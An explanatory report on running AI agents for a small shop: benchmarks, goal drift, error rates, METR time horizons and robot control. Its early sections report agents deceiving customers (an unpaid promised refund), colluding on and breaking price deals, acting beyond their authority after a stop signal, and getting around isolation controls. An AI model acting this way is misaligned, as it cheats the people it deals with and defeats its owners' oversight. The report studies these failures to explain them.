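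The prompt in Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, and some models follow it literally. When a customer asked for a refund for an expired Snickers bar, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed and then didn't pay, on the grounds that "every dollar matters". The agent pursued its specified goal without drifting, but the owner's unwritten expectations about honest dealing had no effect on its behaviour.

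In the competitive version, several agents run machines in the same area and can email each other under human pseudonyms. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began to coordinate prices, and that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. (The article also gives Opus 5's balance as $11,182, but that figure comes from the solo test.)

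An AI agent that behaves better may make less money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model tested, Claude Fable 5, behaved more like the earlier models and gave justifications for its misconduct. Andon Labs suspects that training rewards the misconduct, while the model avoids describing itself as bad. This explanation is a guess, and two models can't establish a trade-off between profit and honesty. An extreme instruction in a simulation may also bring out behaviour that a shop owner's ordinary request wouldn't.

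### Project Vend and other real shops

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods. According to IntuitionLabs, a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in a San Francisco office for several weeks, managing the stock, prices and orders. It lost money at first, partly because of a discount scheme. Real customers can talk to the shopkeeper, whereas those in the first Vending-Bench buy according to a formula. A model trained to be helpful may handle a dishonest supplier better than a customer who asks nicely for a discount.

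A later trial put a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and added a second agent as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. Somebody in the office may well have wanted each of these, so each purchase might have looked like good service. But they made no sense for a kiosk meant to make a profit, and the chief executive agent didn't prevent them.

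By August 2025, Andon Labs was operating seven vending machines with six different models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 to over 500 users and specifies that this is not profit. The company has since moved on to bigger businesses. The conference talk *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes cafes, stores and radio stations run by agents, and explains how their operating histories can become repeatable tests.

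These trials are closer to a tea shop than any simulation is, but they are hard to learn from because when real shops have different models, customers and locations, any of these could explain why one does better than another. The trials do show that an agent can continue to trade without keeping the goal of making money.

### When the goal survives and its limits don't

An instruction usually includes a goal and limits on how to pursue it. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when compaction keeps the goal but drops the limits. Suppose the shop's summary includes "keep Earl Grey in stock" but omits "ask before spending more than $200". If the supplier then offers 300 caddies at a discount for $900, the agent can accept the offer and conclude that it has done its job.

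The Tencent researchers simulated ordinary office work such as sorting email, arranging meetings and releasing software. They varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary left out the limits, and whether a forbidden action was available. The agent always had a permitted way to do the task. They counted a violation only if the agent changed something it had no authority to change, for example by deleting messages or publishing software after a signal to stop.

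In 1,200 runs with five models, violations were concentrated in cases where the limits were missing and the forbidden action was available. The violation rate in those cases was 55%, and it was 62% in ten further kinds of work. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, the rate fell to zero. On four of the tasks, agents whose summary kept the limits never violated them, while agents whose summary omitted the limits violated them 87% of the time.

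So compaction is safe in this respect if the limits survive it. The researchers deleted the limits on purpose, so the 87% doesn't measure how often ordinary compaction deletes them or how often real agents overstep after a summary. It's also debatable whether an agent has "lost control" when it breaks a rule it can no longer see. A new employee who had never heard of the $200 limit might make the same purchase, although a sensible one would ask before spending $900.

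Agents can also overstep even when no text is missing. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 21 agents harmless tasks in realistic settings. In one example, a hospital's AI system is summarising patient records too slowly for a crowded emergency department, and it proposes sending them to an outside service to speed up the work. They found this kind of overstepping across models. Another model wrote the scenarios, and a model judged the answers, with people checking the judgements. How the researchers framed a scenario, including whether they presented it as real, strongly affected the results.

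Ying and colleagues cite both tests of leading models and real deployments in which agents got around isolation controls, used resources without authorisation or interfered with outside systems. A more capable agent can find more ways to reach its goal, including some that its owner never thought to forbid.

### Restating the goal

Repeating the instructions is the simplest remedy, and it works very well when the problem is that they are missing or vague. It eliminated the violations in the Tencent experiment. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini, which had followed the goal unreliably, did so consistently once the instructions said explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including money already in old stocks. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse.

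Keeping the goal in the prompt works less well against a strong pattern in the agent's history or a strong disposition from training. The agents in the trading game still drifted after a long money-making phase, and GPT-5 mini broke the speed rule while the rule was in its prompt. A shop owner should still have the harness copy the goal and its limits word for word into every run, so that they aren't shortened in a summary. The plan file should also give the reason for each subgoal and an expiry date.

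### A second model as a checker

Many harnesses check the result before they let an agent finish. This helps prevent it from stopping too early, but *Learning to Steer* points out that a final check may reveal a deviation only after the agent has done a lot of work. A goal with no end has no final check. A supervisor that follows the work as it happens can step in sooner. One such system, SupervisorAgent, mainly corrects errors and repeated actions, which are easy to recognise. *Learning to Steer* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model to detect and correct drift.

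A checker can be wrong too. Saebo and colleagues found that searching the code for a required line was more reliable than asking a model whether the agent had broken its rule. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails and safety prompts were unstable or had limited effect. The kiosk's chief executive was also a kind of supervisor. If the checker reads the same incomplete summary as the agent, it will probably approve the same $900 order. The checker needs its own copy of the owner's limits. Ordinary software is better at checking anything that can be counted, such as spending.

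### Checking in with a person

A person can notice things that no rule covers, such as a betta fish on an invoice. But an agent will ask for help only if it recognises the need. In the Tencent experiment, asking the operator counted as a safe outcome, yet agents that had lost track of their limits still went ahead in most cases.

Scheduled reviews avoid this problem because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. The owner might look at the accounts and the plan file every Sunday, whether or not the agent has raised anything. In a tea shop, a weekly review is frequent enough to catch most drift, but it would come too late to stop a bad contract signed on Monday, so large or irreversible decisions still need approval in advance.

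There is little direct evidence on how often a person should check on an agent. Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent to act without user input, so it can't show how much a weekly conversation would help. In the first version, the agent that closed its business had written to executives and support staff who didn't exist. A single reply saying that its delivery would come the next day might have kept it from closing.

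### Budgets and stopping rules

A budget limits how much an agent can lose, whatever the reason. It doesn't keep the agent working toward its goal, since the agent can spend $1,000 on a PlayStation as easily as on a few hundred cans of cola. A tight budget can also make an agent give up a good plan before it pays off. For example, a shop has to buy its Christmas stock before it can sell it.

Stopping rules need to be precise, and the harness has to enforce them. The agent in Vending-Bench misremembered a clear rule about bankruptcy and shut down a solvent business. A rule stated only in the prompt can also be lost in a summary. Some agents in the Tencent experiment published software after receiving a signal to stop.

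The tea shop's owner could set the ordering tool to refuse any purchase once the month's spending reaches $1,500. The owner could also have the harness suspend the agent and send a message if two orders in a row fail. The standing instruction could expire on January 31 unless the owner renews it. This would give the open-ended goal "keep the shop profitable" an end point and make the owner decide whether it is still the right goal.

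## How errors accumulate in long tasks

An agent can remember every fact, keep to its goal and still misread a number or order the wrong size. Slips like these matter more as a job gets longer. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps don't influence each other, and one failed step ruins the whole job. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then:

P(success) = pⁿ

| Success per step | Six steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
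|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The tea shop's order took six calls to the model. If each call is correct 99% of the time, one evening's order will probably have no errors, but a month of nightly orders takes 180 calls, and the chance that all of them are correct is 16%. A continuously thinking agent that calls the model every 30 seconds would make 86,400 calls in that month. Even if each call is correct 99.99% of the time, the agent would make about nine errors on average, although some would occur in idle thoughts that never lead to an action.

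Small improvements in accuracy per step also have large effects on long tasks, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An increase from 99% to 99.5%, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, doubles the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to half, from 69 to 138.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents can recover from mistakes. When the shop's agent searched for a "tin" and the supplier sold only "caddies", the agent read the error message and tried something else. So a step should count as failed in calculating *p* only if the agent never fixes the mistake.

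### A half-life for agents

Steps are an awkward unit, since one agent may do in a single call what another does in ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures tasks by how long they take a person. In his model, an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time. If *h* is the agent's half-life, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

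S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by repeating itself. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

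t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% reliability, this is h × (−0.223 / −0.693), or 0.32 of the half-life. The same agent could therefore complete 19-minute tasks at 80% reliability, nine-minute tasks at 90%, and 52-second tasks at 99%.

### Testing the model on METR's data

METR's time horizons provide a way to test this. METR has skilled people do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then try the same tasks, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the scores:

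S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person would need, and the agent may need much more or much less. The horizon is often mistaken for the time an agent can keep running.

Ord's model did reasonably well at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

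Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-failure-rate model much worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 289 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27, about the same as for older AI models. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 27 minutes isn't a direct measurement either, but the gap is probably too wide for the choice of curve to explain.

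### Why success falls so unevenly

The mismatch would make sense if agents became less likely to fail as they got further into a task. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Less than two weeks earlier, Fergus Hamilton had fitted the data with curves that allowed the risk of failure to change, and found that this risk fell with task length for the best models.

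But tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which can produce the same pattern. Suppose 30% of tasks are of a kind that the agent does badly, with a half-life of 20 minutes, while the other 70% have a half-life of ten hours. The success rates at 27 and 289 minutes are then:

0.3 × 2^(−27/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−27/600) ≈ 80%

0.3 × 2^(−289/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−289/600) ≈ 50%

These match METR's figures for Opus 4.5, even though the risk never changes within any task. The agent fails nearly all the long tasks of the difficult kind, so its successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, and the average risk appears to fall. (Many other mixtures would fit equally well. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

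Zhao shows mathematically that the two explanations can't be told apart from a horizon curve, but that they might be from repeated runs of the same task. If the risk is constant within every task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, however much the tasks differ. If the risk falls as an agent goes on, the two-hour run should succeed more often, because its second hour is less risky than its first.

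Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling risk, but the evidence for a rising risk is weak. For all five of the strongest models on METR's original tasks, the pairs of shorter runs did better, which suggests a rising risk. However, the result was weaker on METR's newer set of tasks and disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that the mix of easy and difficult tasks is the same at every length. Zhao is the preprint's only author and used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code.

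Repeated runs give more direct evidence that tasks differ. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, examined cases where METR ran the same agent on the same task several times. In 83% of them, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Knowing which jobs an agent does badly may therefore be more useful to a shop owner than knowing its time horizon.

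The shape of the curve matters most when the job requires high reliability. If the risk of failure were constant, Opus 4.5 would be limited to tasks of about four minutes for a 99% success rate. The mixture above gives just under a minute, and extending METR's curve gives about seven seconds. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. These calculations support him, because three descriptions with the same 50% horizon give 99% horizons that differ more than thirtyfold.

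### The latest time horizons

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. Its replacement, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | Task suite | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Original | 59 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
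| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | At least 16 hours |

The Opus 4.5 value comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the Opus 4.6 value comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that prediction was much too conservative, but she warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

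The intervals are so wide because METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and by early 2026 the best models could do most of the suite. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and METR has often had to estimate how long the longest ones take. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

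The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR switched to the new suite, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably with a 50% success rate. The length of tasks that models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months.

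The update also includes work that requires judgement, and models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why an endless job is different

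An agent can complete a long task without a serious error because the task ends, but a job that goes on indefinitely gives it more chances to fail every day. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours and works around the clock at a human pace. In 30 days it does 720 hours of work, which is 45 half-lives. Its chance of working that long without a failure is 2⁻⁴⁵, or about one in 35 trillion.

The tea shop's agent has an easier job. If each evening's work would take a person ten minutes, the agent does only five hours of work a month and has about an 80% chance of getting through the month without an error. The chance of a full year without an error is only 7%, so the owner should expect failures and plan for them.

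Engineers who maintain servers and factory machines have the same problem, and they usually judge a system by how much of the time it works. With a constant risk, the average time between failures is the half-life divided by ln 2, or about 23 hours for a half-life of 16. If noticing and repairing a failure takes *r* hours on average, then:

share of time working properly = 23 / (23 + r)

An average repair time of one hour gives 96%. The table shows how this changes with slower repairs and with a model that fails half as often:

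| Average time to notice and repair | 16-hour half-life | 32-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 96% | 98% |
| One day | 49% | 66% |
| One week | 12% | 22% |

Only the ratio between the two times matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the half-life. But repairs are often much easier to speed up. Cutting the average repair time from a day to an hour helps as much as making the half-life 24 times longer, which would take about 16 months of progress in models at METR's latest doubling time. A developer might speed up repairs that much in a week by adding an automatic check, which supports the claim that engineering around existing models can accomplish a lot.

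The check has to catch nearly every failure, though. Suppose it catches nine out of ten, and the agent repairs those within an hour. The owner finds the rest at a weekly review, on average three and a half days after they occur. The average repair time then rises to more than nine hours, and the agent works properly only 71% of the time.

Some failures can't be repaired. An agent that works 96% of the time still fails about 30 times a month. If one failure in a hundred is irreversible, such as a payment to a fraudster, the chance of at least one in a month is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Quick repairs can't undo these failures, so the owner still needs to approve large payments in advance.

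### Whether agents catch their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long series of simple steps. They gave the models a complete plan and all the knowledge they needed, so any failure would come from carrying out the plan rather than making it. The models still failed when the series got long enough.

The researchers also found that a model is more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They call this self-conditioning, and the length of the context doesn't fully explain it. It contradicts the assumption behind pⁿ that steps are independent, since one error lowers the chance that later steps succeed. Similarly, agents in the stock-trading game seemed to continue the pattern of their past decisions.

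Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering were less prone to it and could carry out many more steps in a single reply. Most agents now use models that reason, so the problem may be smaller than it was in 2025.

Because of self-conditioning, repairing a mistake should include removing it from the text the model reads next. If the shop's agent orders the wrong size and then corrects the order, the wrong order stays in the transcript as an example the model may imitate. An event-driven agent can start its next run from notes that leave the mistake out, but an agent like Headlong, which puts all its thoughts in one stream, will keep its mistakes in context for longer unless something removes them.

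Ord suggests that people may be better at fixing their earlier mistakes. In METR's data, people had about a 50% success rate on 90-minute tasks but still managed more than 20% on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant risk would predict 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which seems to be an arithmetic slip, and correcting it strengthens his point.) But the figures combine people of different abilities, and such a mixture can make success fall more slowly, just as a mixture of tasks can.

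Retrying is the simplest form of recovery, but an agent that fails a task once will often fail it every time. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time, but Nguyen and Fithian's finding suggests that this estimate is too optimistic. A retry helps most when the agent has new information, such as a useful error message or advice from a person.

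An agent has to recognise that something is wrong before it can recover. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's researchers still have to supervise their agents closely because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. METR's November results suggest that models are weakest at judging work that a program can't check.

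ShellBench, a test from November 2026, shows that checking only the final result can miss safety problems. Agents in the test do everyday tasks with emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which contain outdated information or attempted fraud. About 10% of the attempts with a generally correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch article.

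A tea shop can avoid some of this difficulty because many of its errors show up in numbers. Ordinary software can compare each delivery with the order, and each order with the last invoice, without relying on a model's assessment of its own work. These checks would catch the wrong size of caddy within a day, but not a rude reply to a customer.

### How benchmark tasks differ from real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are neater than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a program can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. An agent running a shop deals with suppliers and customers, has a limited budget, and loses money when it makes a mistake.

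Automatic scoring can also make results look better than they are. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench, the set of real software repairs, human maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. They cited poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions.

METR's horizons are a poor guide to how long a job an agent can do in a particular workplace. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers, because a model that can do week-long programming tasks is clearly better than one that could only do hour-long tasks.

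OpenAI has published figures from one workplace, its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks without human help:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If GPT-6 Astra could do half of all week-long tasks, its success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks should be far above 46%. Agents also succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the software that serves models to users (25%). If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length should square the success rate, so it should fall from 46% on the shorter tasks to 21% on the longer ones. The actual figure was 35%, which again suggests that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty.

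In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the gap to about three or four times. The benchmark estimates are also extrapolations from a general score of model ability. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, though the figures are for different models.

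Agents are also getting better at real work. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. But Naam finds that the length they can complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If both findings hold, agents' ability to do harder work is improving faster than their reliability on easy work.

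A shop most needs an agent that does easy work reliably. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on ShellBench, but it succeeded in all three identical attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. On one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. ShellBench didn't test Muse, Dots or Claude Duet in their own harnesses, which may catch some of these errors before any money leaves the account.

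## How a language model is connected to a robot body

The tea shop's agent can take two minutes to check a bill without causing a problem. A robot that carries tea to customers has much less time, because its surroundings keep changing while the model computes its next instruction. If the robot moves at one metre a second and the model takes two seconds, the robot travels two metres before the instruction arrives, which is far enough to hit a table.

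A robot on wheels can stop to think, but a robot on two legs can fall over while standing still. Treat it as a weight balanced on a one-metre pole. For small angles, a lean grows as follows:

lean after *t* seconds = starting lean × cosh(*t* / 0.32)

Here 0.32 seconds is √(1 m / 9.8 m/s²), and cosh soon grows almost exponentially. A lean of 0.1 degrees barely changes in a hundredth of a second but grows to about 26 degrees in two seconds. Balancing is therefore fairly easy for a controller that makes a hundred small corrections a second and impossible for one that makes a correction every two seconds.

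In *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic by Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), the legged robots needed about 83 commands a second, but language models answered only 0.2 to 0.4 times a second, even without reasoning first. The models were 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model chose its next command. The problem is much smaller for an arm bolted to a table, because it doesn't have to balance.

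### Thinking while the world moves

Speed isn't the only difficulty. Developers train most agents on tasks such as coding, where nothing changes until the agent acts.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on three simple video games that kept running while the model was generating its answer. The game advanced each time the model had generated a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 in the slowest version to 4,000 in the fastest. If the model hadn't chosen an action by then, the game used a default one.

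An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 in the slowest version and 0.05 in the fastest. In one game of Snake, it followed a plan based on where the snake had been when it started planning, and the snake hit a wall. An agent that answered within every step kept up at high speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. A combined agent ran both kinds of model at once. The slow model kept planning, while the fast one chose each move from the latest state of the game and whatever the slow model had written so far. This combination scored 0.58 in the fastest version.

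These games were still slow by a robot's standards, since 4,000 tokens take 80 seconds at 50 tokens a second. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) went down to 50 tokens a move, or about one second, with a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on Snake and Frogger. When trained only on games that waited for its move, the model lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest speed.

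One cause, which the researchers call the stale state problem, is that the model reasons from facts that are no longer true. To prevent this, they trained the model in games that kept running while it reasoned, inserted each new game state into its reasoning as it arrived, and gradually raised the games' speed. On the Snake tasks used in training, the score at the highest speed rose from 0.02 to 0.85.

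The two-model design from 2025 did poorly in these tests, perhaps because its models had only been trained on games that paused until they moved. Tests on two simple games can't show that the new training would work for a robot, and one move a second is far slower than 83 moves a second. But the results suggest that faster chips alone won't solve the timing problem, because models also need training in acting while things change.

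*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents control of simulated robots and tested them on 54 tasks, once with the simulation waiting for the agent and once with it running continuously. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 tasks when the simulation waited and 17 when it kept running. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. Each agent had only one attempt per test, so chance may explain some of the drop.

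The agents also changed their methods when the simulation no longer paused for the model. In 61% of sampled attempts with pauses, the agent sent one short burst of movement at a time and looked at the result. Without pauses, it used a program in 97% of sampled attempts, presumably because a program can react without waiting for the model. Most ways of connecting a language model to a robot similarly have the model choose what to do and something faster handle the movement.

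### Rating the robot's skills

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, one of the first such systems. The robot has a fixed list of short skills, such as "pick up the sponge", each with its own trained controller. SayCan takes a spoken or written request and a camera image, and outputs the name of the next skill to use.

SayCan rates every skill twice. Google's language model PaLM estimates how likely the skill's description is as the next step toward the request. A second network looks at the camera image and estimates the chance that the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. SayCan multiplies the two:

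score = p(right next step | request) × p(skill succeeds | current scene)

Suppose a customer in the tea shop says, "I spilled my tea, can you help?" With invented numbers, the first round might look like this:

| Skill | Right next step | Would succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
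| Pick up the cup | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The language model on its own would choose "pick up the sponge", which would fail because there's no sponge in view. The multiplication selects "find a sponge" instead. Once the robot has found one, SayCan adds that step to the text and rates all the skills again. If the chance of picking up the sponge is now 0.85, that skill will probably have the highest score. The process ends when "done" scores highest. The fixed list also prevents the model from suggesting a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have.

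The estimates of success improved SayCan's plans. In a mock office kitchen, people judged 84% of the plans correct, but only 67% when the researchers removed the estimates. The robot could still fail to carry out a correct plan. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan produced correct plans for all 21 test requests, but the robot completed only a third of them.

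SayCan also breaks down when a skill fails unexpectedly. It observes the scene only between skills, and the language model gets no feedback on whether the last skill worked. If the robot drops the sponge on the way to the table, the plan may continue as if the robot were still holding it.

### Writing code for the robot

A list of skills can't easily express "a bit to the left" or "stop when you see the cup". Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write a short program for each request. The model's input is the request, some worked examples and the names of functions that the robot's software offers. A program for the tea shop might be:

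```
# move the cup away from the edge, 5 cm at a time
while distance_to_edge("cup") < 0.20:
    position = get_position("cup")
    put("cup", position + [0.05, 0])
```

The model runs once to write the loop, which then checks the cup's position after every move without calling the model again, so the robot can react fairly quickly even if the model is slow. Code can also include precise numbers, and the model can choose sensible values for vague words such as "faster".

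The program can't do more than its functions allow. If `get_position` can't detect a clear glass, the loop fails even though the code is correct. Liang and colleagues found that their system did poorly on requests much more complex than the examples, such as building a house out of blocks. They also assumed that every request was possible. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes the general problem as a mismatch between code, which works with exact symbols, and robots, which must deal with contact, imperfect calibration and chance.

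It's also easy to give the model too much credit. *CaP-X* (2026) points out that earlier systems often relied on high-level functions designed by people. In the program above, most of the work happens inside `put`, which somebody has already written. It has to plan a path, grip the cup and set it down without tipping it over.

Newer models can write many of these functions themselves. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a programming agent writes tools for complete motions, such as picking something up and placing it elsewhere. A second agent looks at the scene, chooses a tool and fills in the details. On the real robot, ordinary code sends target positions to the arms about 50 times a second until the motion ends. The second agent then looks at the scene again.

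How soon the model looks again after acting seems to matter a lot. Two models succeeded in 56% of simulated attempts when they chose their next action after every motion, compared with 24% when they wrote a complete program in advance using the same tools. A program written in advance can include checks, but its author has to anticipate what will go wrong.

The tools also raised average success across four models to 53%, from 18% when the models chose each position of the robot's fingertips directly. Much of this gain came from one task, swapping blocks, for which the tools included a suitable procedure. Excluding that task, the averages are 42.5% with the tools and 22.5% without them. Each model attempted each task only five times, so these figures are rough.

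The method is still slow. With the tools, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 9.4 minutes per attempt, compared with 13.8 minutes when it controlled the fingertips directly. That might be acceptable for chores like folding laundry overnight, but not for tasks where someone is waiting, such as serving tea.

### Movements as tokens

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly, so nobody has to write a function for each skill. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) made one by further training models that could already answer questions about pictures.

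A language model can control a robot arm by representing each movement as eight whole numbers. One determines whether the robot stops, three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation, and one sets how far the gripper opens. Apart from the stop command, each quantity has 256 possible values. For example, if the hand could move up to 10 cm left or right in one step, each value would cover about 0.8 mm, and moving 3 cm to the right would be number 166. The model outputs these numbers as tokens, as it does words, and software converts them into movements.

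The researchers trained RT-2 on a mix of robot recordings and the original web data, which helped it keep its general knowledge. It could choose a rock as an improvised hammer, although no robot recording had taught it to. It could also apply a familiar grasp to a new object, but the web data didn't teach it any movements beyond those in the recordings.

RT-2 was also slow. Its largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on several specialised chips in the cloud and produced one to three movements a second, while a version with 5 billion parameters produced about five. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that RT-1, the much smaller predecessor of RT-2, also ran at only three a second. These rates are high enough to move a can slowly across a table, but much too low to catch one.

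### Predicting a second of movement at once

The π models deal with this by predicting many movements at once. *π0* (2024) describes a model that outputs 50 movements at a time, a group called an action chunk. *RoboQuest* (2026) used a later model, π0.5, to predict chunks of 20 movements for a simulated robot. The robot carried out 20 movements per second, so each chunk lasted one second.

Predicting movements in chunks can also reduce the build-up of errors, as *Rho* (2026) notes. A model that chooses each movement separately makes 20 decisions a second, and each small mistake puts the robot in a slightly less familiar position for the next decision. A model that predicts one-second chunks makes only one decision a second, which covers 20 coordinated movements.

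The π models don't divide movements into 256 values. A part of the network called the action expert produces continuous numbers by a method called flow matching. During training, the developer takes a demonstrated chunk *A*, generates random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

A^τ = (1 − τ) ε + τ A

The mixture ranges from pure noise at τ = 0 to the demonstration at τ = 1. The network learns to predict *A* − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To produce a new movement, it starts from noise and takes a few steps in the direction it predicts. If a joint should turn ten degrees and the random starting value is two, the right direction is +8. Four equal steps then take the value from two to four, six, eight and ten.

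Starting from noise helps when there are several good ways to move. Suppose the robot's arm goes around a teapot on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. A model that learned the average movement would drive the arm into the teapot. With flow matching, some starting noise values lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one.

While the robot carries out a chunk of movements it has already chosen, it can't use new camera images to adjust them. It also pauses between chunks if it waits for the model. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes a remedy called real-time chunking, in which the robot keeps following the old chunk while the model computes the next one. The method also guides the new chunk to agree partly with the old one, so that the arm doesn't jerk when the robot switches between them.

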